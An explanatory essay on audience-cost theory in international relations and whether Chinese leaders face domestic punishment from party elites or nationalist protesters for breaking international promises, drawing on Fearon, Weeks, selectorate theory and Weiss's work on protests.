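# Whether autocracies such as China can generate audience costs for international promises

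## What an audience cost is, and why a promise might need one

An audience cost is the extra punishment a leader suffers at home for making an international commitment and then breaking it. Voters, party elites, army officers or protesters can impose it, and it can range from embarrassment to removal from office. Political scientists took up the idea in the 1990s to explain how rival governments come to believe each other's threats. They have since applied it to alliances and other promises, but still disagree about whether autocrats face such costs. The disagreement matters for China because other states have to decide how far to rely on its leaders' promises about territory, trade, weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

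Suppose a government promises not to build a certain weapon, and everyone can see that it would gain by building one after its rivals have relaxed. Other governments learn little from the promise alone, because a government that meant to cheat would say the same thing. No court can reliably force it to comply. Other governments therefore need some reason to think that breaking the promise would leave the government's leader worse off than keeping it. Foreign retaliation or trouble at home might provide that reason.

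The general remedy is older than the term "audience cost". Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s applied game theory to the problem of how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend interests all over the world. Schelling argued that a state can make a commitment believable by tying its own hands, so that it can't go back on its word or would at least suffer for doing so.

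### Fearon's argument

The political scientist James Fearon traced audience costs to domestic politics. His 1994 paper, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treats a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds on in the hope that the other will give up. At any moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate.

Neither leader in a dispute knows how much the other values what is at stake or how willing the other is to fight for it, and both have reason to exaggerate. A private claim to be resolute is therefore weak evidence. But a leader who backs down in a public confrontation incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation continues. Leaders who are unwilling to fight do best to back down early, while that cost is low, so staying in is evidence of resolve. If the cost grows large enough, a leader may come to prefer fighting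 to backing down, and an opponent who sees this has good reason to give way.

In the model, relative audience costs determine which side is more likely to back down once a crisis has begun, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so. Surprisingly, military strength and national interests that both sides can observe have no direct effect at that stage, because both governments knew about them beforehand and chose to enter the crisis anyway.

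Fearon expected that side to be the democracy. The usual reasoning is that elections let citizens remove a leader at little personal risk, whereas anyone who moves against a dictator may end up in prison. Democracies should then be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies, so two democracies might have less to fear from each other.

In Fearon's model, the side with higher audience costs tends not to back down. The claim that elected leaders have the higher costs is a separate assumption about politics, which one can doubt while accepting the model. Fearon's own list of audiences that had mattered historically included kings, rival ministers and politburos as well as mass publics.

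### Revealing an intention and changing it

An audience cost can make a promise believable by revealing what the leader already intends. The leader risks punishment only for breaking the promise, so one who plans to break it may prefer not to make it. An audience cost can also change what the leader later wants to do, by making it worse to break the promise than to keep it.

Scholars have often treated tying hands and sinking costs as the same thing, as Martin (2010) points out in *International Institutions*. Martin credits Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, with separating them. A leader ties hands by creating a cost that falls later, and only if the leader fails to follow through. A leader sinks costs by incurring them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover them whatever happens next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*,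 distinguishes the two by when the cost falls and whether it depends on the leader's later conduct.

A leader who accepts a future penalty for cheating sends a signal now and also changes the later choice of whether to cheat. Martin matches commitment with tying hands and signalling with sinking costs, which is a little too neat for audience costs. Fearon counts both devices as signals.

There is evidence that the binding effect occurs in practice. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) fitted a model of escalation to monthly records of military disputes between 1993 and 2007. They found that in 78% of ordered pairs of countries, audience costs encouraged a country to stand firm and pressed its opponent to back down. This figure depends on their model and concerns threats rather than promises.

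The penalties that bind leaders to their statements will occasionally push a government into using force when it would otherwise have held back. Fearon made this point during the Syrian crisis of 2013, when President Obama had to decide whether to act on a "red line" against chemical weapons. Fearon's post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, *“Credibility” is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013), took issue with commentators who wanted presidents to make only threats they would carry out, but also to use force only when the national interest of the moment required it. Under the second rule, a president's earlier statements would mean nothing. Statements carry information only if leaders sometimes face a penalty for ignoring them.

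An audience cost makes it harder for a leader to back out later. That can be dangerous when the leader has made a threat, but it is the main reason a promise of restraint might need one. Other countries want the leader to keep holding back even when changed circumstances make it inconvenient. A promise that only showed the leader was sincere on the day of signing would be worth much less to them.

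### The cost as a difference

Leaders suffer at home for all sorts of foreign policies, and most of that suffering has nothing to do with broken promises. If a public hates a weapon, it will punish a leader for building it whether or not the leader ever forswore it. So the audience cost has to be a difference:

audience cost = punishment for promising and then reneging − punishment for the same policy with no promise

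Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) observe in *The accountability of politicians in international crises* that scholars use two baselines for audience costs as if they were the same. The political scientist Michael Tomz's survey experiments compare how respondents judge a leader who enters a crisis and backs down with how they judge one who stays out. In Fearon's war of attrition model, the comparison is with a leader who goes on to fight. Tomz's baseline is closer to the definition above, because it holds the outcome roughly constant (the country does not fight) and varies the earlier commitment. The choice matters because a comparison between keeping and breaking a commitment also picks up what the audience thinks of the policy itself.

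By this definition, a leader who backs down can incur an audience cost even if the public is delighted to have stayed out of a war. The test, as Fearon argued in The Monkey Cage, is whether the leader would rather never have made the threat than have made it and then retreated. A leader who is popular for retreating might have been more popular without making the threat, which people often overlook when they take public approval as proof that there was no audience cost.

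The difference need not be positive. Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, asked why voters would punish a leader caught bluffing, since bluffing can be a sound move, as it is in poker. Ashworth and Ramsay worked out which rule for keeping or dismissing leaders would serve citizens best if citizens cared only about outcomes and not about consistency. Under the best rule, a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down always has a lower chance of staying in office than one who left things alone. This penalty discourages leaders in a weak position from starting crises in the hope of a generous settlement. Whether citizens should also prefer a leader who fights to one who backs down depends on the costs of war. When those are low, the best rule gives a leader who backs down a better chance of staying in office than one who fights.

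So a rational audience can have reason to punish its leader for reversing course, at least in a crisis the leader started. This argument does not automatically apply to a leader who promises restraint and then breaks the promise in a way that benefits the country.

### When the mechanism can work

Jessica Weeks makes the main case that autocracies can generate audience costs, with a theory of how ruling elites coordinate against a leader. She derives three conditions that any country, democratic or not, must meet to generate them. Some domestic group must be able and willing to punish the leader. That group must think worse of a leader who makes a commitment and then reverses it than of one who did the same thing without committing. And outsiders must be able to see that the leader risks being punished.

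Weeks gives two reasons why an audience might mind a reversal. It damages the country's reputation, which weakens its position in future bargaining, and it may suggest that the leader is incompetent. Weeks argues that neither reason is unique to democracies. Foreign governments must also be able to see the risk to the leader, but they only need to know that a politburo's members could remove the leader if they chose, not what those members think about a given dispute. Countries with very new institutions tend not to meet this requirement, because nobody yet knows whether the written rules are followed in practice.

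The audience must also find out that the leader has broken a commitment. Weeks gives this little attention, since regime insiders will usually know when their leader has retreated from a public threat, but it is a serious obstacle for ordinary citizens. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) ties audience costs to citizens' ability to punish a policy they would have rejected had they known what the leader knew. Citizens learn about the policy from politicians, who have their own motives, or from media that may be noisy or biased.

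A small calculation puts these pieces together. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let b be what the leader gains by breaking the promise, after subtracting any punishment the policy would have brought anyway. Let h be the chance that the audience hears of the breach, k the chance that it can then punish the leader, and c the extra loss if it does. The leader keeps the promise when

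b < h × k × c

If b = 10, c = 100 and h = 0.5, the leader breaks the promise when k is 0.1, because the expected penalty is only 5, and keeps it when k is 0.3, because the expected penalty is 15. The turning point is k = 0.2. Because the terms multiply, a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of another. With h below 0.1, even an audience certain to punish what it discovers would not deter this leader.

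The same numbers show revealing and binding at work together. Keep k at 0.3, so that the penalty is 15, and suppose that other countries reward the promise with a concession worth 12. Three leaders who differ only in how much they want the weapon would then face these payoffs:

| Gain from the weapon (b) | Build it, having promised nothing | Promise and keep the promise | Promise and build it anyway |
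|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | −3 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 37 |

The leader who gains nothing from the weapon promises and keeps the promise. The leader with a gain of 10 would have built the weapon, but now does better by promising and holding back. The leader with a gain of 40 would build the weapon either way and makes no promise, because a false one would bring a concession worth 12 and a penalty of 15. Every leader who promises is therefore telling the truth, as in Fearon's 1997 model, where leaders never bluff in equilibrium. If the concession rises to 20, however, the third leader would promise and cheat, so a promise that wins a large concession needs a larger penalty to deter cheating.

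This assumes that foreigners know the values. If k is really 0.3 but a foreign government puts it at 0.1, that government will expect cheating and offer nothing, even though the leader would have kept the promise. Credibility also may not rise steadily with the penalty. In experiments, Quek found that hands-tying signals were no more credible with a low penalty than with none, and became more credible only when the penalty was high. A small chance of trouble in the politburo may therefore not make a leader's promise any more credible abroad.

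### Threats and assurances

Almost all of this theory developed around threats, which are commitments to do something harmful if the other side misbehaves. An assurance is a promise not to do something harmful. A leader breaks a threat by doing nothing, usually in full view, after an adversary has openly defied the country. Breaking an assurance means taking the harmful action, perhaps in secret and perhaps years later, and the country may be stronger for it. That tends to lower h, and it may lower c as well, because an audience that would be humiliated by a retreat could see a broken assurance as shrewd.

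The best-known example of a costly promise of peace is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's trip to Jerusalem, where he spoke for peace before the Israeli parliament. Morrow argues in *The strategic setting of choices* that Israel could trust Sadat after the speech because it caused him so much trouble at home. But that trouble came from making the promise, whereas an audience cost in the strict sense requires people at home who will object if the promise is broken. Egyptians who were angry about the speech had no obvious reason to punish Sadat for going back on it, and some might have been pleased. The speech could therefore show that Sadat was sincere without doing much to hold a later Egyptian government to peace.

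Scholars disagree about whether a leader of China would face punishment at home for breaking an international promise. Some argue that party elites can punish a leader who breaks a commitment, and that foreign governments know this. Others point to a nationalist public, whose anger the government can encourage but may be unable to control afterwards. Sceptics think neither group punishes leaders reliably enough for another country to count on it.

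## The case that ruling elites punish leaders who break their word

A dictator needs generals, police chiefs and party officials to carry out orders, and these people can sometimes remove the dictator. Two theories try to explain when they would, and people often conflate them when arguing that autocracies have audience costs. Selectorate theory is about what a leader's supporters stand to lose if somebody else takes over, while Jessica Weeks's theory is about whether they can organise against the leader without getting caught. The two theories can lead to quite different conclusions about a country like China.

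### What supporters lose when a leader falls

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, S is the electorate and the voting rules determine W. In a single-party state, party membership can put someone in the selectorate, while W is often a small group of powerful people. The same four political scientists expanded the theory in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

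Leaders keep their coalitions together with public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, such as contracts and bribes, which go only to supporters. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, each could get $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If the leader needs 100, each would get only $10, so they would rather have the public good. Leaders with small coalitions therefore rely mostly on private goods, which their supporters can lose if the leader changes.

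A challenger has to win over some of the leader's supporters and can promise them a great deal. But once in office, the challenger will choose a lasting coalition from the whole selectorate, and nobody knows beforehand who will be in it. Someone who helps the challenger into power has a W/S chance of a permanent place. The current leader has already chosen a coalition and can promise its members that the benefits will continue.

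For example, suppose a supporter receives $100 a year in private goods and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. All the payments from next year onwards are worth $900 today. These figures are invented and leave out public goods.

| W/S | Risk of exclusion | Expected loss from a change of leader | One-off payment needed to win the supporter over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | $450 | $550 |
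| 1/10 | 90% | $810 | $910 |
| 1/100 | 99% | $891 | $991 |

The last column includes the $100 that the supporter gives up this year by defecting. As W/S falls, supporters lose more by defecting, so the leader can keep them while offering less than the challenger does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders survive most easily when W is small and S is large. In the model itself, the incumbent always survives, so they explain differences in survival by assuming that a leader who has kept more money in reserve can use it to buy loyalty in a crisis.

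### Foreign punishment aimed at the leader

Selectorate theory alone does not explain why anyone would care if a leader broke a promise to foreigners. McGillivray and Smith offer a reason in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000). They also address the harder case in which the country gains from the broken promise.

They use a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a government gets 4 if it cheats a cooperative partner, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both cheat and 1 if it cooperates and its partner cheats. Suppose first that each country answers cheating by ending cooperation with the other for good. A government that cheats then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation can last only if both governments value the next round at least half as much as this one (a discount factor, δ, of at least 1/2).

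Now suppose that foreign governments blame the leader and not the country. They refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but start again with a successor. The people can therefore end the punishment by replacing their leader, at a cost of K. They will do so if

K ≤ δ(R − P) / (1 − δ)

where R is the payoff when both sides cooperate and P is the payoff when both cheat. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, they will replace the leader if it costs them 9 or less. A leader in this position stands to lose office by cheating. If being in office is worth 10 a round, the leader will keep cooperating with a discount factor as low as 1/11. (With a discount factor that low, though, the people would pay no more than 0.1 to replace a leader, so removal would have to be almost free.)

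The people may even have wanted the leader to cheat. If replacing a leader reduces their payoff by 0.5, they get 3.5 in the round when the leader cheats and is replaced, compared with 3 for honest cooperation. They still have good reason to dismiss the leader, because doing so returns them to 3 a round afterwards, while keeping the leader would leave them with 2. This is the best answer in either theory to the worry that nobody at home would punish a leader for profitably breaking an assurance.

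This mechanism depends heavily on foreign governments, however. They have to find out about the breach, punish it and be ready to forgive a successor, and people at home have to know this. An essay from the Hoover Institution that draws on the same research points out that citizens have less reason to depose a leader if they don't know the punishment would then stop. The original model assumes that everyone sees who cheated. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith 2005) later used a noisy version of the game to study how deep and reliable an agreement this kind of punishment can support.

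McGillivray and Smith think the mechanism does little to restrain autocrats. Removing one may take mass unrest or even civil war, so the people put up with the punishment. In their example, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the 1991 Gulf War because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. Jordan lost years of aid, but Hussein kept the throne until he died in 1999. The Gulf states then quickly offered money and trade to the new government, though his son Abdullah seemed unlikely to change much.

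Both leaders also have to be easy enough to replace. If either is not, cooperation is no easier than when punishments target whole countries instead of their leaders. So if a Chinese leader is secure at home, American voters' ability to remove their president doesn't make cooperation easier.

The model treats the people of each country as a single actor with a single cost of replacing the leader. In an autocracy, the people who matter are the members of the winning coalition, and selectorate theory gives an idea of what replacing the leader would cost them. If foreigners withhold cooperation worth $60 a year to the supporter in the table until the leader goes, getting it back is worth $540 today. With W/S at 1/2, that is more than the $450 the supporter would expect to lose by replacing the leader, so the supporter would be better off with a new one. With W/S at 1/10, the expected loss is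 $810, so the supporter stays loyal.

Selectorate theory offers doubtful support for the view that Chinese leaders face audience costs. A small winning coalition and a large selectorate give a leader loyal supporters who have a lot to lose from punishing a broken promise. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, think the theory's account of political survival fits China, which they describe as having a tiny winning coalition and a large selectorate.

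### Who belongs to China's selectorate

China specialists disagree about who really has a say in choosing the country's leaders. Susan Shirk focused on the Communist Party's Central Committee, which formally elects the Politburo. She described a system of "reciprocal accountability", in which top leaders choose the committee's members, who then have some influence over the leaders. Dali Yang objected that Shirk had neglected party elders and the military and relied too much on economic policy. Gallagher and Hanson, who review this debate, think it is still unclear how reciprocal accountability works.

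W/S depends heavily on the answer. The Central Committee has about 200 full members and the party has about 100 million. If a leader needs the support of 100 people and the selectorate is the Central Committee, W/S is 1/2, as in the first row of the table. If the selectorate is the whole party, W/S is one in a million, and a supporter who helps to bring down the leader has practically no chance of a place in the next coalition. Selectorate theory therefore implies that elites have some ability to punish a leader if the Central Committee is the selectorate, but hardly any if the whole party is.

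Looking for a precise number may be a mistake. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson question how useful the two concepts are in autocracies where formal institutions for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter. The available data are also crude. The 2003 book assigns China, Vietnam and North Korea identical values of W and S for nearly the whole period it covers, so these numbers can't distinguish a leader who answers to a politburo from one who purges it.

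Gallagher and Hanson argue that who is in the coalition matters at least as much as its size. Deng Xiaoping and his allies built support for economic reform by bringing more provincial officials into the Central Committee, without changing the committee's size much. Selectorate theory doesn't account for this because it assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. The same probably applies to international promises. Officials whose careers depend on foreign investment have more reason than generals to object to a broken trade agreement, and generals might welcome a broken promise about weapons.

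### Removing a leader as a coordination problem

Weeks's 2008 theory begins with a different obstacle, which is that people plotting against a leader have to trust each other. She compares a plot to a stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The stag is better, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, so each will hunt it only if fairly sure that the other will too.

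Suppose two members of a politburo would both like a new leader. Each gets 6 by doing nothing and 10 if they move against the leader together and succeed, while one who moves alone gets 0. Each should move only if the chance that the other will join is above 60%. If moving alone leads to prison, valued at −50, the chance has to be above 93%. If a new leader would dismiss them both, making success worth only 5, neither should move even if certain that the other would join.

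Without the threat of prison, the two officials could talk honestly and agree on a plan. But if the leader has informers, admitting disloyalty is dangerous, so people pretend to be content. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Officials may all want the leader gone and never find out that the others agree.

Weeks argues that elites' ability to punish a leader depends largely on who controls the secret police and appointments. If the secret police answer to a politburo or a junta, the leader will find it harder to spot and punish critics. Officials with their own standing in the party or army can expect a career under the next leader, but relatives and protégés usually can't, which may be why so many dictators promote them. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, and their careers depended on his staying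 in power.

### Khrushchev and the personalist rulers

Weeks's main example is Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964. The plotters waited until they were sure they had the support of the KGB, majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium (as the Politburo was then known), and party officials across the country. Khrushchev had no police force of his own, and the KGB was independent enough of him to keep the plot secret. Nearly all the other top officials kept their jobs afterwards.

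Joseph Stalin had led the same party, but he controlled the secret police and could dismiss, imprison or kill officials at will. After he died in 1953, the party gave civilian bodies outside the leader's exclusive control much of the KGB's power to try and sentence people. So the existence of a ruling party did not determine whether elites could punish a Soviet leader, since they could punish Khrushchev but not Stalin.

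Outsiders could see some of this at the time. In September 1961, the London *Times* asked whether a military clique was putting pressure on Khrushchev. After he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, it reported domestic criticism of the decision, and in 1963 it covered his political standing for months. A foreign government reading these articles would have known that others could decide whether he kept his job.

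Khrushchev's removal is harder to count as an audience cost. His colleagues removed him two years after the Cuban crisis, when they had plenty of other complaints, and much or all of the punishment may have been for his policies rather than for a broken commitment. The episode is good evidence that Soviet elites could remove a leader and that outsiders could tell, but weak evidence about what would lead them to do so.

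Weeks contrasts these elites with those under personalist rulers. Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and put many relatives in positions of power. Augusto Pinochet of Chile and other dictators kept moving officials from post to post so that none could build up a following. Foreigners can see how hard it is for officials to act against such a leader, so they learn less from his threats. Members of Argentina's military junta, by contrast, removed three leaders between 1976 and 1983.

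To sort other countries, Weeks draws on a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes and adds some categories of her own. These are her expectations for the main types:

| Regime | Can elites punish the leader? | Can outsiders tell? | Audience costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-party | Usually | Yes | Likely |
| Military | Usually | Yes | Likely |
| Monarchy in which the royal family rules together | Usually | Yes | Likely |
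| Personalist | Rarely | Yes, they can see the leader is secure | Unlikely |
| Monarchy in which the king rules alone | Rarely | Yes, they can see the king is secure | Unlikely |
| New democracy or other new regime | Sometimes | No | Unlikely |

Her figures on how often countries resist military threats broadly fit this pattern. But countries within each category vary a lot, and whether a particular country's elites would punish a leader for breaking his or her word can change while its official institutions stay the same.

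Weeks developed the theory in a 2012 article and a 2014 book about which autocracies start conflicts. According to *Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021), the later version classifies regimes by whether elites can restrain the leader and whether the leader is a civilian or a soldier. Civilian regimes with a party that restrains the leader, which Weeks calls "machines", turn out to be the most peaceful. This supports the idea that party elites can restrain a leader's foreign policy. It is weaker evidence that they punish broken promises, since elites who would punish a leader for a foolish war might accept a broken agreement if the breach benefited them.

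### Why elites can do without a free press

A free press and free speech are important to any theory in which voters punish leaders, because they help voters find out what their leader has done and that other people are angry too. Weeks argues that elites in an autocracy have other ways of learning both, and don't need the rest of the country to know or care. A leader who made a public threat and then backed down would have trouble hiding it from other members of the regime. If the leader doesn't control the police, those members can also talk to each other without much risk.

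This argument is convincing for a public threat but less so for a secret breach. A leader might tell only a few officials about a hidden weapons programme, probably the ones running it. The officials who could remove the leader may then know little more than the public, or may have approved the breach themselves.

### Where the two arguments disagree

In both theories, the leader's fate depends on a small group of insiders, which may be why people confuse them. Supporters in selectorate theory stay loyal because they fear that a plot will succeed and the new leader will then drop the people who helped. In Weeks's theory, they mainly fear that the plot will fail and they will go to prison. She recognises that they could also lose office after a successful plot, but thinks this danger varies from one autocracy to another, whereas in selectorate theory it depends on W/S, the size of the winning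 coalition relative to the selectorate.

Khrushchev's fall supports Weeks on this point. Nearly all of his colleagues kept their posts, so they were not gambling on places in a new coalition. Selectorate theory also largely leaves out secret police. In the model, a challenger makes supporters an open offer, and the leader can't arrest anyone for considering it.

Weeks also disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what a small winning coalition means. They think it makes a leader safer, especially if the selectorate is large. Weeks thinks a small coalition may be a sign of a powerful leader who has packed high offices with loyalists, but need not be. A junta of a few officers is about the smallest possible coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect it to be loyal if many other officers could replace its members, while Weeks expects it to hold its leader to account,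 as Argentina's did.

The two theories also differ on why people punish a leader. In McGillivray and Smith's extension, people remove a leader who cheated so that foreigners will cooperate again. In Weeks's theory, elites punish a leader for damaging the country's reputation or looking incompetent. Her theory does not require a foreign government to single out the leader, but it does require elites to think the breach was bad for the country or badly handled.

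Perry extends the institutional argument from threats to agreements. A dictator who shares power with a party needs institutions that reassure insiders, who worry that the dictator will push them aside. Perry argues that these institutions also make policy harder to change, so another party-based regime can expect an agreement to last, even under a new leader. Pairs in which both states had strong parties were 44% less likely to get into a militarised dispute than mixed pairs. This evidence is indirect, because states can avoid disputes without having made or kept any promises.

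The finding is also less encouraging for relations between China and democracies. Perry found that pairs of a democracy and a strong-party autocracy were more likely to get into disputes than other mixed pairs. Having a ruling party on each side has not always prevented conflict either. China and the Soviet Union celebrated their friendship in 1950, but relations soured within six years and they had several militarised disputes in the 1960s and 1970s. Weeks could reply that Mao Zedong had too much personal power for his party to restrain him. If so, the strength of a Chinese promise depends on how far the party controls its leader at the time, and that can change before the promise falls due.

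## The case that nationalist protest binds Chinese leaders

Party elites turn against a leader in private, so foreign governments have to infer that danger from the country's institutions, but they can see a crowd outside their own embassy. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) that authoritarian leaders can use anti-foreign protests to show that they are vulnerable at home and that backing down would be dangerous. (Jessica Weeks, whose theory concerns elites, is a different person.) Weiss's 2014 book, *Powerful Patriots*, applies the argument to protests in China between 1985 and 2012.

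The Chinese government tolerated anti-Japanese demonstrations in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996. It let people march against the United States in 1999 but stopped them in 2001. It has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue Chinese nationalists care about most. Weiss thinks much of this pattern reflects what the government wanted foreigners to believe about its intentions.

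### How permission becomes a signal

When a foreign government angers the Chinese public, China's leaders have to decide quickly whether to allow protests. Early on, police can stop a protest by warning a few organisers, although this makes the government look unpatriotic. If the police hold back, other people conclude that it is safe to join, and the crowd can grow very fast. Some will bring complaints about corruption, inflation or confiscated land. By then, to end the protest, the police may have to use force against thousands of people waving the national flag.

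Chinese leaders have historical reasons to worry that nationalist protests could turn against them. The students who marched in Beijing on 4 May 1919 were angry that Japan would take over Germany's rights in Shandong, but they were just as angry with Chinese officials, and they set fire to a minister's house.

Any large crowd might turn on the government, so allowing protests is risky however the dispute ends. The risk is greater if the government settles without the apology protesters have been demanding, because they will be angrier with it. Suppose that serious unrest would do the government 100 units of harm, and that with crowds in the streets the chance of unrest is 2% if the government stands firm and 10% if it gives way. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore any risk of unrest without protests.) Allowing the protests creates an expected loss of 2 whatever the government does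 next, which is a sunk cost. Giving way adds an expected loss of 8, which is what ties the government's hands. A government that would have gained 5 by settling without protests now does better to stand firm, while one that would have gained 20 still settles.

A government that means to settle has little reason to run these risks, so other countries can take a decision to allow protests as a sign of resolve. They may also want to calm the crisis for their own sake, because a crisis with angry crowds could escalate or endanger their citizens. Weiss argues that this gives them more reason to make concessions and avoid challenging the status quo.

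Permission to protest is informative only because the government could have refused it. Where anyone may demonstrate, a protest reveals little about what the government wants. If stopping a patriotic protest usually does an authoritarian government some harm, stopping one early is also informative, because it shows that the government wants to keep compromise possible.

Testifying at a US commission's 2013 *Hearing on "China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas"*, Weiss compared Chinese leaders who point to angry crowds with an American president who tells foreign negotiators that Congress has tied his hands. Deng Xiaoping made this kind of argument to Japanese officials in 1987, warning that students had strong feelings about Japan and that further problems would become impossible to explain to the public.

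### Belgrade in 1999 and Hainan in 2001

Weiss tests the argument on two crises between China and the United States. The first began in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had hit the building by mistake, which few people in China believed. Students marched on American diplomatic buildings in Beijing and other cities, and the authorities let them through and provided buses. Crowds in Beijing threw stones at the embassy and trapped the ambassador, James Sasser, inside for days. In Chengdu they set fire to the American consul's residence. Hu Jintao, then China's vice-president, went on television to support lawful protest and warn people against going too far. President Clinton apologised publicly, and the United States later paid compensation to the victims.

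On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Students again wanted to demonstrate, but this time the government forbade it. The crisis ended after the United States wrote in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission, but did not accept blame for the collision.

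Weiss finds that China's handling of the protests affected what American officials believed about its resolve. The clearest evidence concerns the 2001 collision. *Jessica Chen Weiss*, an interview in The Diplomat, quotes John Keefe, then special assistant to the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Keefe recalled that the Chinese government had stopped students from venting their anger and had repeatedly stressed that the collision should not become a major affair in US-China relations. So at least one American official close to the negotiations noticed the ban and saw it as part of an effort to contain the crisis.

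Weiss also gives an example from the talks over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Premier Zhu Rongji persuaded the American negotiator Charlene Barshefsky that he would lose his job if China had to let foreigners own 51% of telecommunications and insurance firms. The Americans settled for 50%. Weiss treats this as a concession won through popular pressure, though a premier who fears for his job is presumably afraid of his colleagues as well.

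China obtained an expression of regret in both crises, but they differed in too many ways to show how much the protests mattered. In 1999 the United States had bombed a Chinese embassy and had good reason to apologise whether or not anyone protested. In 2001 each side blamed the other's pilot, and China was holding 24 Americans, which gave it bargaining power even without protests.

### The protests against Japan in 2005 and 2012

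In the spring of 2005, Japan was seeking a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, and new Japanese textbooks had angered many Chinese people by playing down wartime atrocities. The Chinese government was worried about the bid too, and it largely tolerated the protests that followed, according to RANE's *China Looks to Contain Nationalist Protests* (2012). They grew into a boycott of Japanese goods and attacks on Japanese businesses. One march, which the government encouraged, drew 20,000 people, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why Chinese are protesting Japan again*.

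By mid-April the leadership had decided to calm the situation. According to an analysis reproduced in China Digital Times' *Anti-Japanese protests pose challenge for China*, this was partly because the government had come close to losing control. The analysis also described signs that Hu Jintao's rivals in the party were using the crisis to criticise his foreign policy. If that is right, crowds and elites are not separate audiences, because a leader's rivals can use a protest against him.

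Japan did not get its seat, and Japanese officials blamed the protests. But China could have blocked the change without them, since amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. The protests may still have made China's opposition more believable or easier to justify.

The protests of 2012 were much larger. They concerned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. In August, after Japanese activists landed there, the Chinese authorities tacitly approved demonstrations in several big cities but not in Beijing. Analysts quoted in *Beijing approves anti-Japan protests while avoiding deeper row with Tokyo*, in the South China Morning Post, said the demonstrations gave officials a bargaining chip. The Japanese government still bought three of the islands from a private owner in September. That month, *Nationalism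 and Anti-Japan Demonstrations in China* (Weiss 2012) cited reports of protests in as many as 120 cities, some of which had turned violent. A few slogans called for Japan's extermination.

Some protesters also accused their own government of being too soft. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese leaders may come to regret anti-Japan protests* warned that this could leave incoming leaders, including Xi Jinping, with fewer options. The Jamestown Foundation's *China and Japan Turn the Screw over Island Dispute* reported that on 17 September, after attacks on Japanese interests and complaints from Tokyo, the Chinese government promised to protect Japanese citizens and property. The demonstrations soon died down.

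The protests failed to change Japanese policy, since Japan bought the islands and kept them. China followed the protests with tougher action, launching maritime patrols around the islands that Stanford APARC's *Powerful Patriots* (2014), a notice for a talk by Weiss, describes as unprecedented. The patrols fit the idea that the protests showed resolve, but the Chinese government may have planned to send the ships anyway.

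### Which cities protested

If the Chinese government thinks nationalist crowds are dangerous, it should be more careful with them in places where unrest is likely. In *The Political Geography of Nationalist Protest in China*, Jeremy Wallace and Jessica Chen Weiss (2015) identified 377 anti-Japanese protests in 2012, spread across 208 of China's 287 prefectural cities.

Protests were more likely in cities with more state-led patriotism and in those with more students and migrants, who find it easier to join a protest. But they were less likely in cities with many unemployed graduates or large ethnic minorities, and more likely where local leaders were well established. Wallace and Weiss conclude that local fears of unrest affected how much room people had to protest. Without those fears, one might have expected more protests in cities with many unemployed graduates, who have plenty of free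 time and grievances.

The finding supports Weiss's claim that officials see nationalist protest as a risk, but it also makes protest a less reliable signal. If officials limit protests where they would be most dangerous, the ones foreigners see are disproportionately the safe ones. A map of protests in 208 cities may therefore overstate the threat to the government. Weiss similarly advises foreigners in The Diplomat not to read too much into what happens in Beijing and Shanghai, because the authorities watch those cities especially closely and protests there may be heavily scripted or absent.

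### Whether it matters who made people angry

Many observers think that the Chinese government manufactures the anger. If so, foreigners have little reason to take it seriously. OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, maintains that the Communist Party has repeatedly instigated anti-Japanese protests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nationalism and China-Japan Island Disputes* traces the anger to propaganda about Japanese atrocities and heroic Chinese resistance, which the party has used since the 1980s to try to shore up its legitimacy.

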